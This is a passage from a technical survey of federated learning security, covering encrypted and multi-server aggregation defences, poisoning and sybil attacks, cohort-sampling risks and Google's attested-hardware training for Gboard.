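| Length limit based on the median length | 88.3 | 70.9 | 19.8 | 21.8 |
| Limited distance from a reference update | 96.5 | 79.8 | 30.8 | 29.1 |
| Direction similar to the last shared update | 86.3 | 71.4 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| SLVR | 97.4 | 83.0 | 83.6 | 73.3 |

When attackers only added noise, flipped signs or flipped labels, every rule kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 between 77% and 80%. Norm bounds therefore stop crude attacks, but on the two harder tasks an attacker who kept updates just inside the bound ruined the model.

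A fixed threshold can also exclude honest clients. In another experiment, Choi and colleagues started with 100 clients that held handwritten digits, then repeatedly switched 20 of them to photographs of house numbers or added 20 new clients that held them. Two rules with thresholds based on a public set of handwritten digits rejected every update from the clients with photographs, because those updates were much larger.

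### Splitting the check among several servers

With more than one server, clients can divide their data so that no single server can read it. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017), in *Prio*, developed this approach for collecting usage statistics, such as how many phones have a certain app. Each client splits its value into random shares that add up to the value and sends one share to each server. Here is an example with two servers and arithmetic that wraps around at 97:

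| Client | Private value | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 38 |
| 2 | 0 | 25 | 72 |
| 3 | 1 | 90 | 8 |
| Total | 2 | 78 | 21 |

The servers publish 78 and 21, which add up to 99, or 2 modulo 97. A single share is a random number and reveals nothing.

A malicious client could share the value 50 instead of 0 or 1, and neither server could detect it from its share. Prio requires each client to attach a proof that its value is valid, also split into shares. The validity test is a series of additions and multiplications. For example, $x(x-1) = 0$ holds only if $x$ is 0 or 1. Servers can add hidden numbers by adding their shares, but multiplying them requires extra communication between the servers. The client knows the values, so it does the $M$ multiplications itself and encodes them in three polynomials. At the points 1 to $M$, $f$ gives the first factors,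 $g$ the second factors and $h = f \cdot g$ the products.

The servers then check that $h(r) = f(r)\,g(r)$ at a random point $r$, which takes one joint multiplication instead of $M$. If the client gave a false value for any product, $h$ differs from $f \cdot g$. Two different polynomials of degree at most $2M$ agree at no more than $2M$ points, so checking a random point from a large enough range almost always detects the false value.

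With five servers around the world, Prio was 5.7 times slower than collecting the data with no privacy, while conventional zero-knowledge proofs were 267 times slower. For a survey of 434 yes-or-no questions, each Prio client needed 26 milliseconds of computation.

Prio needs only one honest server to protect privacy, but all its servers must be honest to guarantee a correct result. In the example, server B could publish 31 instead of 21 and change the total from 2 to 12 undetected. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh decided against protecting the result from dishonest servers because doing so would weaken privacy and slow the system. They also acknowledge that false values can pass Prio's checks. Prio can reject a reported speed of 100,000 km/h, but not a report of 90 km/h from a car travelling at 60.

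Engineers at Cisco, Cloudflare, Google and the non-profit ISRG are writing a common specification for this approach. Their draft, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), is likewise designed so that no server sees an individual measurement as long as one server is honest.

### Two servers and a distance filter

Prio was not designed for large models. *FLiPD*, by Chandran, Önen and Schneider, reports that a client using Prio would have to upload 59.1 megabytes for an update with 100,000 weights, compared with 0.4 megabytes without protection. The upload with ELSA is only slightly smaller, at 51.6 megabytes.

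FLiPD brings the upload back to 0.4 megabytes. Each client sends one server a short random seed, which the server expands into a mask as long as the update. The client sends the other server its update combined with the same mask. The two servers then jointly count the bits in which each pair of updates differs, add up each client's differences from all the others, and drop any client whose total is more than two standard deviations from the mean. Neither server learns which clients they dropped. Each server then adds noise to the sum for differential privacy (DP).

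Both servers must follow the protocol and not collude with each other, although one of them may collude with all but one of the clients. For 100 clients with 100,000 weights each, the servers exchange 7 gigabytes per round, nearly all of it for the filter.

The filter fails if there are too many attackers. Suppose a share $a$ of the clients are attackers who all have the same total, and the honest clients all have another. The attackers' distance from the mean, in standard deviations, is then

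$$\sqrt{\frac{1-a}{a}}$$

If 10% of clients are attackers, the distance is 3 and the filter removes them. At 20%, the distance is exactly 2, so the filter keeps them all.

FLiPD lets two servers filter hidden updates with little work for the clients, but it made the model less accurate than plain averaging in six of eight tests by Chandran and colleagues. They ran an unencrypted version with 20% attackers, on phone-sensor data and handwritten digits. When attackers flipped labels on the digits, for example, accuracy was 68.8% with FLiPD and 77.2% without it. Part of the loss comes from the defence itself, since accuracy on the sensor data fell from 93.3% to 86.7% even without an attack.

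### Testing updates on other clients' data

SLVR uses a more demanding test. A server with clean data can judge an update by how well the resulting model performs, as some of the server-side rules do. Choi and colleagues use the clients' own data instead, without showing it to anyone. They rely on secure multi-party computation, in which several machines compute with shares and learn only the final result. Each round has four steps:

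1. Each client splits its update and a small random sample of its training data into shares, and sends these to a committee of computing nodes. The nodes can be servers or clients.
2. For each update, the nodes randomly draw $2m+1$ clients whose samples will test it, where $m$ is the assumed number of malicious clients.
3. On each sample, the nodes measure how much more accurate the client's model is than the last shared model. They drop the $m/2$ highest and $m/2$ lowest scores and average the rest.
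4. They discard the $m$ updates with the lowest averages and any that exceed a norm bound, then reveal the sum of the others.

With 10 malicious clients among 100, 21 testers score each update. On average about two of them are malicious, and the nodes drop the five highest and five lowest scores, which is usually enough to remove the false ones. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, malicious testers gave every malicious update the highest possible score and every honest one the lowest. SLVR still reached 73.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 29.1% for the best of the simpler rules. However, these attackers were trying to ruin the model. A backdoor barely affects accuracy on honest data, so this test would probably miss it.

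SLVR also adapted to the clients who switched to house numbers, because their data became part of the test. But Choi and colleagues turned off the norm bound for that experiment, so they have not shown that the full system both adapts and resists attacks.

More than half of the nodes must be honest. The nodes learn neither the scores nor which updates passed. But collusion can expose more than in ordinary federated learning, because clients hand over shares of raw training examples. If enough nodes collude, they can read those examples directly, without reconstructing them from gradients.

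The main obstacle is overhead. For 20 clients and a ResNet-18 image network, testing the updates on ten examples per client took 7 minutes over a simulated local network and 58 minutes over a simulated long-distance one. At the slower speed, 500 rounds would take about 20 days. Choi and colleagues ran every node on one laptop, and much of the work could run in parallel, so separate machines might be faster. However, they did not measure overhead with more than 20 clients, although they tested robustness with 100.

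### Encrypted scoring with a single server

Many organisations have no independent partner to run a second server. *VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025) uses a single server and functional encryption, in which a key lets its holder learn one chosen function of the encrypted data and nothing else. Here, the function is a weighted sum of the clients' models.

The server trains a reference model $W_0$ on its own clean data and sends it to the clients. Each client encrypts its model $W_i$ and computes a score:

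$$y_i = \max\left(0, \frac{\langle W_i, W_0 \rangle}{\langle W_i, W_i \rangle}\right)$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when two models point in broadly the same direction. The client proves in zero knowledge that the score matches its encrypted model, and contributes a share of the decryption key. The server checks the proofs, combines the key shares, decrypts $\sum_i y_i W_i$ and rescales the result to the length of $W_0$.

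Suppose the reference is $(1, 0)$. A client with the model $(2, 0)$ gets a score of 0.5 and adds $(1, 0)$ to the sum. If it sends $(20, 0)$ to gain influence, its score falls to 0.05, so it still adds $(1, 0)$. A client that sends $(-2, 0)$ scores zero.

VFEFL requires at least two honest clients and an honest-but-curious server that keeps its reference data clean. The server also learns every client's score, a leak that Cai and colleagues consider negligible because one number reveals little about a whole model. But if only one client scores above zero, the decrypted sum is that client's model multiplied by its score, so the server can recover the model by dividing by the score. Requiring two honest clients doesn't prevent this, because one of them may score zero.

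Their robustness theorem is weak. It covers any number of malicious clients, but guarantees only that the final model is within $2\lVert W_{\text{opt}} \rVert$ of the best model, $W_{\text{opt}}$. A model with every weight set to zero, which has learned nothing, is half that far away. The experiments are more encouraging, as accuracy fell by less than 0.1% when 20% of clients were malicious and sent random models. The defence also withstood enlarged updates and attackers who adapted to the rule.

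In a test on handwritten digits, one round took the server about 27 minutes on a laptop, mostly for decryption. The work grows with the size of the model. Encrypting 1,000 weights and proving the score took a client about 1.6 seconds, so a million weights would take about 26 minutes.

### Noise that cancels between clients

Filtering under encryption is slow because medians and distances are harder to compute than sums. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) avoids this by letting the server read the updates after clients have added noise to them. Most of the noise cancels when the updates are summed.

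Before training, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random seed, as in secure aggregation. In every round, client $i$ clips its gradient $g_i$ and adds two kinds of Gaussian noise:

$$\tilde g_i = g_i + \bar v_i + \sum_{j \ne i} v_{ij}, \qquad v_{ij} = -v_{ji}$$

Clients $i$ and $j$ generate the paired noise $v_{ij}$ from their shared seed, and only client $i$ knows $\bar v_i$. The paired noise is much weaker than a cryptographic mask, so an extreme update still stands out. Clients also average their noisy gradients over successive rounds before sending them, which makes attackers easier to spot.

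The server finds the direction in which the updates vary most, reduces the weight of those farthest out in that direction, and repeats. It then uses the weighted average from the pass in which this maximum variation was smallest. It needs only an upper limit $m$ on the number of malicious clients, which must be less than half of all clients. The median and trimmed mean work less well here because their errors grow with the number of model parameters, $d$.

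Allouah and colleagues proved a combined result on privacy, robustness and accuracy. Suppose the honest clients' average error is strongly convex, the gradients have length at most $C$, and training runs for $T$ rounds. Both kinds of noise have variance

$$\frac{32\,C^2\,T \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 (n-m)}$$

Each client's whole dataset then has $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP, even if all the malicious clients give their seeds to the server. After many rounds, the model's remaining error is at most of the order of

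$$\frac{(m+1)\,C^2 d \log(1/\delta)}{n^2\varepsilon^2} + \frac{m\,C^2\log(1/\delta)}{n\varepsilon^2} + \frac{m}{n}\,G^2$$

where $G$ measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ. The last term is the price of non-IID data and would remain without any privacy. For large models, the first term is the main cost of privacy. The table compares it with the best possible rates for local and central DP, leaving out constants and logarithms.

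| | Order of the error | Relative to central DP, for $n = 100$ and $m = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Central DP | $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 1 |
| Shared seeds | $(m+1)\,d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 11 |
| Local DP | $d/(n\varepsilon^2)$ | 100 |

Shared seeds come close to central DP when there are only a handful of attackers. But if attackers make up a tenth of all clients, the advantage of shared seeds over local DP stays at about tenfold no matter how many clients join.

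In the experiments, 100 clients with IID data trained for 30 rounds. With five attackers, the model reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits and 72% on pictures of clothing, the same as central DP with no attackers. Local DP reached only about 30%. When the five attackers also gave their seeds to the server, which requires more noise, accuracy on digits fell by 8%. The privacy guarantees were weak, with $\varepsilon$ between 26.4 and 39.6. Even the lowest value allows an outcome to become about 300 billion times as likely.

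The "untrusted" server in this work is honest-but-curious, so it is assumed to run the filter correctly. The theorem also fails if the server can surround a client with sybils, because it would then know nearly all of that client's seeds and could subtract the paired noise, leaving only the small part that the client generated alone. *Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025), the slides for a conference talk by the same researchers, lists two other routes to nearly central accuracy, which are cryptography and a trusted shuffler that mixes up the clients' messages. Shared seeds need almost no cryptography after the initial exchange, so this method has the lowest overhead of those described here.

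### A client that poisons the model to spy on others

All these systems hide updates from the server, but the server sends every new model back to the clients. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue et al.) studies a malicious client that works alone and uses these models to reconstruct other clients' data. The server in this scenario is trustworthy.

The attacker takes part in two consecutive rounds and subtracts one model from the next. Dividing the difference by the step size gives the combined gradient of the whole cohort:

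$$g = \frac{w_t - w_{t+1}}{\eta}$$

It then searches for matching images, as a curious server would, and uses a pretrained image generator to limit the search to plausible images. The attacker doesn't know how the server combines updates, so it tries several possibilities, including plain averaging and approximations of the median and Krum.

The attacker also poisons the model, because gradients reveal more while the model is still poorly trained. In tests with ten clients, one attacker who reversed the sign of its updates cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 81.4% to 48.1%. Of the three kinds of poisoning tested, sign reversal also tended to give the most accurate reconstructions. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker needs only the models that every client receives.

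Some defences made matters worse. The 10% to 15% improvement in image quality mentioned earlier is modest and came from tests on small greyscale pictures with few clients. Yue and colleagues expect reconstruction to become harder as more clients take part. Still, the result shows that protecting against one threat can increase the other.

Robust aggregation can make it easier for an attacker to reconstruct clients' data. It leaves fewer clients in the average, so each remaining client's data has more influence on the result. Krum is the extreme case because the server applies only one client's update, and the difference between two successive models exposes that update to everyone who receives them. Filters can also slow training by discarding honest updates, which keeps the model longer in the early stage, when it reveals more about clients' data. When the attacker sent honest updates and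 only observed, Krum, the median and two newer filters all made reconstruction easier than plain averaging did.

During the first 20 rounds, stronger local noise led to better reconstructions of client data, apparently because it slowed training more than it hid the data. Later, the strongest noise did protect clients. These results are consistent with differential privacy, which sets a ceiling on leakage but does not guarantee that leakage below the ceiling falls steadily as noise increases.

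Conversely, noise that hides honest updates makes malicious ones harder to filter out, so combining the two defences doesn't guarantee the benefits of both. When the attacker reversed signs or planted a backdoor, Krum combined with local noise gave the attacker better reconstructions than no defence. On the clothing images, the combination also reduced the accuracy of the backdoored model from 58.9% to 17.6%.

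## What it takes to assume that some clients are benign

Most of the defences described so far need other clients to be benign. Researchers usually state this requirement as a single number, such as "at most 20% of clients are malicious". The requirement also depends on unstated assumptions about which clients are counted, what they have to do, who checks that they are real and who picks them.

### The population and the cohort

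A share of malicious clients can refer to everyone who might take part or only to the cohort in one round. The server applies a robust rule to one cohort at a time, so the rule's guarantee depends on the share in that cohort. Suppose a share $p$ of a large population is malicious and the server draws $n$ clients at random. The chance of getting at least $k$ attackers is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

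With $p = 0.2$ and $n = 10$, a cohort contains two attackers on average, but about 3.3% of cohorts contain five or more. Krum tolerates three attackers in a cohort of this size, and 12% of cohorts exceed that limit. In a run of 200 rounds, attackers would exceed Krum's limit about 24 times and hold at least half the places six or seven times. Larger cohorts make this much rarer:

| Cohort size, with 20% of the population malicious | Attackers hold at least half the places | Attackers exceed Krum's limit |
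|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3% of rounds | 12% of rounds |
| 20 | 0.26% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 2 rounds in a million | 8 rounds in a million |
| 100 | Less than 1 round in a billion | Less than 1 round in a billion |

A standard bound shows how quickly the risk falls:

$$P\left(X \ge \tfrac{n}{2}\right) \le \left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^n$$

At $p = 0.2$ the bracketed term equals 0.8, so each extra client cuts the bound by a fifth, and 93 clients bring it below one in a billion. At $p = 0.45$ the term is about 0.995, and reaching the same level takes more than 4,100 clients. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) analyses robust training with random cohorts. It likewise warns that training may not converge if cohorts are too small, and derives a sufficient cohort size.

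Many published tests avoid the problem by keeping a benign majority in every round. Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning*, kept the settings of two such tests, including a 45% malicious population, and changed only the sampling, drawing 10 of 100 clients at random each round. Attackers then hold at least half the places in about 50% of rounds and a strict majority in about 25%. The backdoor's success rate rose gradually, with sudden jumps in rounds where attackers outnumbered benign clients.

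On traffic-sign photographs, a backdoor with a visible trigger succeeded 100% of the time against DeepSight and FoolsGold and 92% against Multi-Krum. FLAME limited it to 46%, but accuracy on ordinary signs fell to 51%. MESAS, another recent filter, had worked well when benign clients always outnumbered attackers. With random cohorts it stopped this backdoor, but accuracy on ordinary signs was only 24%. A population that is 45% malicious is an extreme case, and at 20%, rounds in which attackers outnumber benign clients would be far less frequent. But a few such rounds may be enough, since a backdoor can persist after the round in which attackers plant it.

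Ali and colleagues propose a filter that does not need a benign majority in each round. The server slightly alters about 50 images so that models misclassify them. Backdoored models tend to put the altered images in the attacker's target class with unusual confidence. The server splits the updates into two clusters, keeps the cluster that shows less of this behaviour, and maintains a trust record for every client. In the main tests, no backdoor succeeded more than 9% of the time. The filter did worse with strongly non-IID data, where one backdoor succeeded up to 45% of the time and accuracy sometimes collapsed. The filter also needs an honest server that can read each update and recognise clients from one round to the next.

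### What a benign client has to do

A benign client must meet at least four separate requirements: it must have genuine data, compute its update correctly, run whatever defence the system relies on, and not share secrets with an attacker.

A client can meet some of these requirements and fail others. The attackers in the experiments by Ali and colleagues are "honest-but-malicious", meaning that they follow the protocol but train on poisoned data. Such a client does not weaken secure aggregation, because its masks still hide everyone else's updates. A phone that trains correctly on genuine messages but passes its secret shares to the server does the model no harm but weakens other clients' privacy.

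A client can fail to run a defence without being malicious. A phone with an old version of the app might leave out its share of the noise in distributed DP, and an owner might turn off FLIP's search for triggers to save battery. Honest clients can also lack the data a defence needs, as some of BaFFLe's voters do.

Cryptographic protocols place further requirements on benign clients. In VFEFL, Cai and colleagues count a client as malicious if it submits a wrong key share, even if its model is sound, because one wrong share can make decryption fail.

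The percentage of clients that one paper assumes to be benign can't simply be carried over to another. Suppose 90% of clients have honest data, 95% keep their secrets and 80% run the defence. If no client fails more than one of these requirements, only 65% meet all three, and a system that combines robust aggregation with distributed DP has to be designed for that figure.

### How many clients attackers might control

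Nguyen and colleagues write that malicious clients often make up just 0.01% to 1% of the total in practice. The range seems to come from Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, who compared poisoning research with conditions in production systems in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021). But they consider only up to 0.1% practical for attackers who just manipulate data, and up to 0.01% for attackers who break into devices and edit updates. They also tested 1%, but called it impractically high.

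These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from a count of compromised phones. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google. The argument for the limits is mainly about cost. On an app with a billion installations, such as Gboard, the 25% compromise rate that many attack papers assume would mean 250 million phones. Even 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost about $2.5 million at the paper's price of $25 each. The attacker would also have to evade malware detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training code. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that anyone with such a botnet could make money from bank fraud or ransomware instead.

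At these rates, attackers who wanted to ruin the model did limited damage. On handwritten characters, plain averaging reached 83.4% accuracy without an attack, 81.4% when 0.1% of clients poisoned their data, and 73.4% when 0.01% altered their updates. With a robust aggregation rule, even 1% of clients attacking usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The experiments did not cover backdoors, which need not lower accuracy.

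When only a small share of clients are attackers, most of each cohort will be benign, but many rounds can still include an attacker. If 0.01% of clients were attackers, a cohort of 6,500 phones would contain 0.65 attackers on average, and about half of all rounds would include at least one. At 0.1%, a typical round would include six or seven.

The estimate also assumes that the operator already blocks sybils. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) examines what happens when it does not. (Houmansadr co-wrote both papers.) An attacker can run many fake phones on one computer with free emulation software, without breaking into anyone's device. Mozaffari and colleagues assume that control of a hacked device costs $1 and that one device in 100 has the target app and real data. Making up 10% of a system with 1,000 clients then costs $10,000 with compromised clients and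 $112 with fake ones.

Fake clients are less effective because the attacker has no real data for estimating honest updates. To get round this, Mozaffari and colleagues had the attacker compromise a few real clients, train an image generator on their data and give the generated images to the fake clients. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, when the server used the median and 20% of clients were malicious.

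| Attackers | Assumed cost | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fakes | $251 | 32.8% |
| 3 compromised clients and 247 fakes | $300 | 11.7% |
| 200 compromised clients | $20,000 | 10.6% |

The attacker did nearly as much damage for $300 as for $20,000, but these prices are assumed and the system is small. Making up 10% of the clients in an app with a billion real users would mean paying the same price for each of about 111 million fake clients. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that outsiders can't inject fakes on this scale into Gboard or Siri. They are more concerned about smaller applications built on third-party software, networks of cameras and routers, and social-media platforms that already have many fake accounts.

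Both papers consider outside attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that an attacker could more plausibly control a double-digit percentage of clients as an insider at the app's developer, but that such an insider would probably control the server too. They set this case aside because poisoning research normally assumes an honest server. Without that assumption, we can't use the cost of breaking into phones to estimate how many clients an attacker can control.

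### When clients fail together

The sampling calculation treats each place in the cohort as an independent draw, which is reasonable if attackers compromise clients one at a time. But phones in the same project run the same app, often with the same third-party components. One way to build a botnet, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues, is to compromise a popular app or software kit and exploit unpatched security holes.

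Suppose each client has a 1% chance of being malicious. If the chances are independent, attackers will practically never control half of a cohort of 100. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that someone tampers with an app update that every client installs. Each client's risk is still 1%, but there is now also a 1% chance that the whole cohort is malicious. Drawing 10,000 clients instead of 100 would not reduce that risk, because one tampered update would compromise them all.

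Shared software also undermines defences that rely on a committee. More than half of the decryptors on Willow's committee must be honest, but if they all run the same program, a flaw in it could expose every decryptor's key share. Ten organisations that use independently written software may form a safer committee than 100 identical phones.

Organisations are not automatically independent either. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider edited updates an unlikely threat among banks and hospitals, because contracts bind these organisations and professionals maintain their software. That makes each one harder to compromise, but if they all buy their training software from one vendor, an attacker needs to compromise only that vendor.

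On phones, the most obvious shared point of failure is the operator, which usually supplies both the app and the server. A malicious operator can ship an update that stops the app from adding noise. Every client then stops being benign at once, even though the phones' owners have done nothing wrong.

### How many honest clients each defence needs

The defences differ widely in how much they require of other clients. The last column of this table gives the number of fake or colluding clients, in a cohort of 100, that is enough to violate each defence's requirement.

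| Defence | What it protects | Honest clients needed | Fakes that break the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local DP | Privacy | None besides oneself | No number is enough |
| Median | The model | More than half | 50 |
| Krum | The model | Slightly more than half, from $n > 2m + 2$ | 49 |
| Secure aggregation, with $t = 67$ | Privacy | At least 67 | 34 |
| Distributed DP with even shares of noise, full guarantee | Privacy | All | 1 |
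| VFEFL | Privacy | Two | 99 |

A defence can fail even when its assumption about benign clients holds. The median and Krum require a benign majority, but Fenaux and colleagues broke 13 existing backdoor defences with at most four attackers among 20 clients. VFEFL requires just two honest clients, but even then the server can recover a model if only one client has a score above zero.

The figure for secure aggregation follows from the condition $2t > n + n_C$, which holds with 33 colluders but not with 34.

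The full guarantee of distributed DP is the easiest to break. If each client adds an equal share of the required noise, a single missing share leaves the total too small. Dividing the noise by $M-1$ instead of $M$, as in the version described earlier, allows for one missing share. *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) calculates the privacy loss for 700 clients training on handwritten characters, with 70 taking part in each of 50 rounds. If 40% of the participants left out their noise, $\varepsilon$ rose from the planned 6 to 11.8, so the likelihood of an outcome could change by a factor of roughly 130,000 instead of 400.

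### When the server picks the clients

Except for local DP, every defence in the table depends on honest clients in the cohort, and the server normally decides who is in it. A server with 99 sybils can fill the rest of a 100-client cohort around one real client and break every one of these conditions. Honest clients outside the cohort do not help. If there are a million of them, the 99 sybils make up less than 0.01% of the population, which is within even the strictest limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical. An operator could therefore truthfully report that 99.99% of its clients are benign, even though those clients give no protection to the one it has targeted.

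Jiang and colleagues make the same point with 100,000 clients, 99% of them honest. The other 1,000 are more than enough to fill a cohort of a few hundred. In Lotto, their system for choosing participants, the clients select themselves by a lottery that others can check:

1. The server announces the round number and the size of the population. A client refuses to continue if the size is below a minimum that it considers safe.
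2. Each client uses a secret key to turn the round number into a random number and a proof that it did so correctly. It volunteers only if the number falls below a threshold.
3. The threshold is set to attract about 30% more volunteers than the round needs, and the server picks the final cohort from them.
4. The chosen clients check one another's proofs and sign the list of participants, so that the server can't show them different lists.

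A sybil can't keep trying until it wins, because each key gives only one valid number per round. The server can cheat in the third step by rejecting only honest volunteers. But the surplus is small, so this multiplies the average share of dishonest participants by at most about 1.3. If 20% of the population is dishonest, the server can raise the average dishonest share of a cohort to about 26%.

Jiang and colleagues calculated how well the lottery protects 200,000 clients when 1,000 of them collude with the server and each cohort has 200 clients. A server that picks clients freely can always fill more than 5% of a cohort with colluders. With the lottery, the chance of this is about one in eight million. For a model of handwritten characters trained with distributed DP, $\varepsilon$ was 1.8 with the lottery and 265 without it. In tests with up to 700 clients, the lottery made rounds at most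 10% longer.

The lottery greatly increases the number of sybils the server needs for an attack. In the example above, the server needs 34 sybils to break secure aggregation if it picks the cohort. With the lottery and a million real clients, it would need roughly 350,000 for the average cohort to include 34, even if it rejected as many honest volunteers as it could.

As with any random selection, this protection disappears if the server can register sybils freely. Jiang and colleagues therefore rely on a key registry that checks identities and is outside the server's control. They give the example of Hong Kong Post, which requires a personal identity document before it issues a digital certificate, but few people would provide one to help train a keyboard model.

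Operators may also have legitimate reasons to choose clients, such as preferring fast phones or useful data. Jiang and colleagues allow the server to exclude the least suitable clients before the lottery, but a malicious server could use this step to exclude only honest ones. If 5% of the population is dishonest and the server removes 75%, dishonest clients can make up as much as 20% of those who remain. Clients can limit the damage by insisting on a larger minimum population.

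None of this is necessary if every client takes part in every round, which Jiang and colleagues note is possible with tens or hundreds of clients. Twenty hospitals under contract can agree on a list of members and their keys before training starts. The server then doesn't choose a cohort and can't add a member unnoticed. The hospitals therefore only have to judge how many of the named members might be dishonest or compromised, which a phone's owner can't do for thousands of strangers.

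## Attested hardware in place of trust in the operator

A phone's owner can't see what a server does with an update. But if the server's hardware supports attestation, the phone can check which program will receive its data, and send nothing to a program it doesn't recognise.

### Remote attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) encrypts the memory of whatever runs inside it, so that the machine's administrator can't read the data. The current data-centre versions, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect a whole virtual machine. Isolation alone is no help to a phone, which sees only messages from a company's server and can't tell whether they come from a TEE. Remote attestation provides the missing evidence:

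1. When the virtual machine starts, the chip computes a hash of its initial memory. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the software changes.
2. The chip signs the hash with a key derived from a secret built into it.
3. The first piece of software hashes the next before starting it, and so on up to the application that will handle the data. The application adds a public key of its own to this chain of evidence.
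4. The phone checks the chip's signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with the ones it accepts. If everything matches, it encrypts its data with the application's public key.

If an operator deletes the line of code that adds noise, the program's hash changes and the phone sends nothing. The operator could run an unmodified copy alongside the altered one and show the phone the unmodified copy's attestation evidence, but then only that copy could decrypt the data.

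A reviewer can't tell from a hash what a program does. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) sets out the design behind Google's later systems, in which the code is open source and anyone can compile it into exactly the same file. A reviewer can therefore read the code, compile it and check that the compiled file's hash is the one the phone accepted.

### Google's training system

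Google first used this design to count things across many phones. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, announced a system that, as InfoQ (2025) reported, found new words for Gboard in more than 900 languages and replaced a method based on local differential privacy (DP). In October 2026, Daly and colleagues announced a version that trains models. A training run has five steps:

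1. Engineers write a training program in Python and include it in an access policy, which lists the only software allowed to process the data. The policy goes into a public log.
2. A key service, which itself runs in TEEs, creates the encryption keys.
3. The phone checks that the log contains both the key service's software and the access policy. It then encrypts its training data, ties the policy to it cryptographically and uploads both.
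4. The training program starts in another TEE and attests itself to the key service, which releases decryption keys only to software named in the policy.
5. The program trains the model with central DP, shares the work among further TEEs that it has checked, and releases only results with noise added.

The phone has to verify only the key service's attestation, and the key service then checks everything else. The phone can therefore upload once and disconnect, even if training starts days later. The log also stops the server from showing different policies to different phones, much as comparing fingerprints stops it from sending them different models.

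This reverses the original idea of federated learning. McMahan and colleagues wanted training data to stay on the phone, but here the data leave it in encrypted form and the server computes the gradients. In 2024, Daly and colleagues had already redefined federated learning in terms of clients' control over their data and its uses, instead of where the computation happens. Using TEEs doesn't require moving the training to the server. Daly and colleagues note that in Meta's Papaya system, phones still compute the updates and the TEEs on the server only combine them. Google moved the training because phones limited the size of the models and were often unavailable when the server needed them.

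The reversal makes a failure more damaging, because an attacker who decrypts an upload has the training data itself. With only an update, the attacker would still have to reconstruct the data behind it and might recover only part of it. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) are sceptical about a similar move in private messaging, where people expect only the participants to have access to a conversation.

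In return, the system solves the sybil problem that made distributed DP ineffective, because the program in the TEE adds all the noise, however many of the uploads are fake. Google's system uses hardware to provide the protection that Boenisch and colleagues had hoped to get from cryptography.

### Stopping repeated runs

An operator who can't change the program might try to run it many times on the same data and average out the noise. Using the same noise in every run would be worse because, as Eichner and colleagues point out, the operator could run the program with and without a target's data and subtract the results to recover the target's contribution exactly.

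The key service keeps a record of how each program has used the data, and a TEE can release a result only by updating that record in the same step. The operator can't get around the record by restarting the service. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that the record and the decryption keys are held in the same memory, so a restart would destroy both and leave the uploads unreadable.

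After a crash, training has to resume without repeating a release. Suppose a program publishes a model every ten rounds and saves its progress after every round. If it crashes in round 206, it may resume from any of the saves from rounds 200 to 205. Resuming from an earlier save would make it publish the round-200 model again with different noise.

The keys also expire. With a 30-day limit, a program that starts six days after the first upload has 24 days to produce its results. This limit is weaker than the others because the TEEs have no trustworthy clock and rely on the operator for the time. An operator could keep the data readable for longer by slowing the clock after the uploads arrive.

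### Results for Gboard

Daly and colleagues compared the new system with the older one on two keyboard models. The table reports privacy loss as zCDP $\rho$, where smaller is better.

| | Older system | TEE-based system |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model: contributions | From 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices | 17.8 million uploads, all used |
| English model: most rounds one device can join, out of 5,000 | 8 | 3 |
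| English model: fewest rounds between two contributions | 561 | 1,822 |
| English model: noise multiplier needed for $\rho = 0.232$ | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| Live test in English: $\rho$ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Live test in English: training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

In the older system, 6.5 million phones received a task for the Japanese model but never finished one, often because someone unplugged the phone or left the wi-fi network. Preparing an upload takes much less work, so it rarely fails. Google collected the 17.8 million uploads in about six days, and most of the available phones that sent nothing had no suitable data.

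Because the program has all the uploads in advance, it can also space out each phone's contributions. In the Japanese run, each contributing phone took part in about 1.1 rounds on average, compared with 2.3 in the older system. Fewer and more widely spaced contributions need less noise for the same guarantee, which explains the drop from 9.54 to 5.16.

In a live test, Google compared the new English model with the existing one on two groups of 3.5 million phones each. Typing speed and the rate at which people changed Gboard's suggestions were about the same in both groups. When the models' privacy guarantees are converted to $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy with $\delta = 10^{-10}$, $\varepsilon$ is at most about 4.7 for the new model and at most 8.3 for the old one. This lowers the worst-case change in the likelihood of an outcome from a factor of about 4,000 to about 100.

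Most of these gains come from gathering the data in one place. An operator that everyone trusted could have achieved the same gains without TEEs by collecting what people typed. Attestation makes it possible to gather the data without giving the operator access to it.

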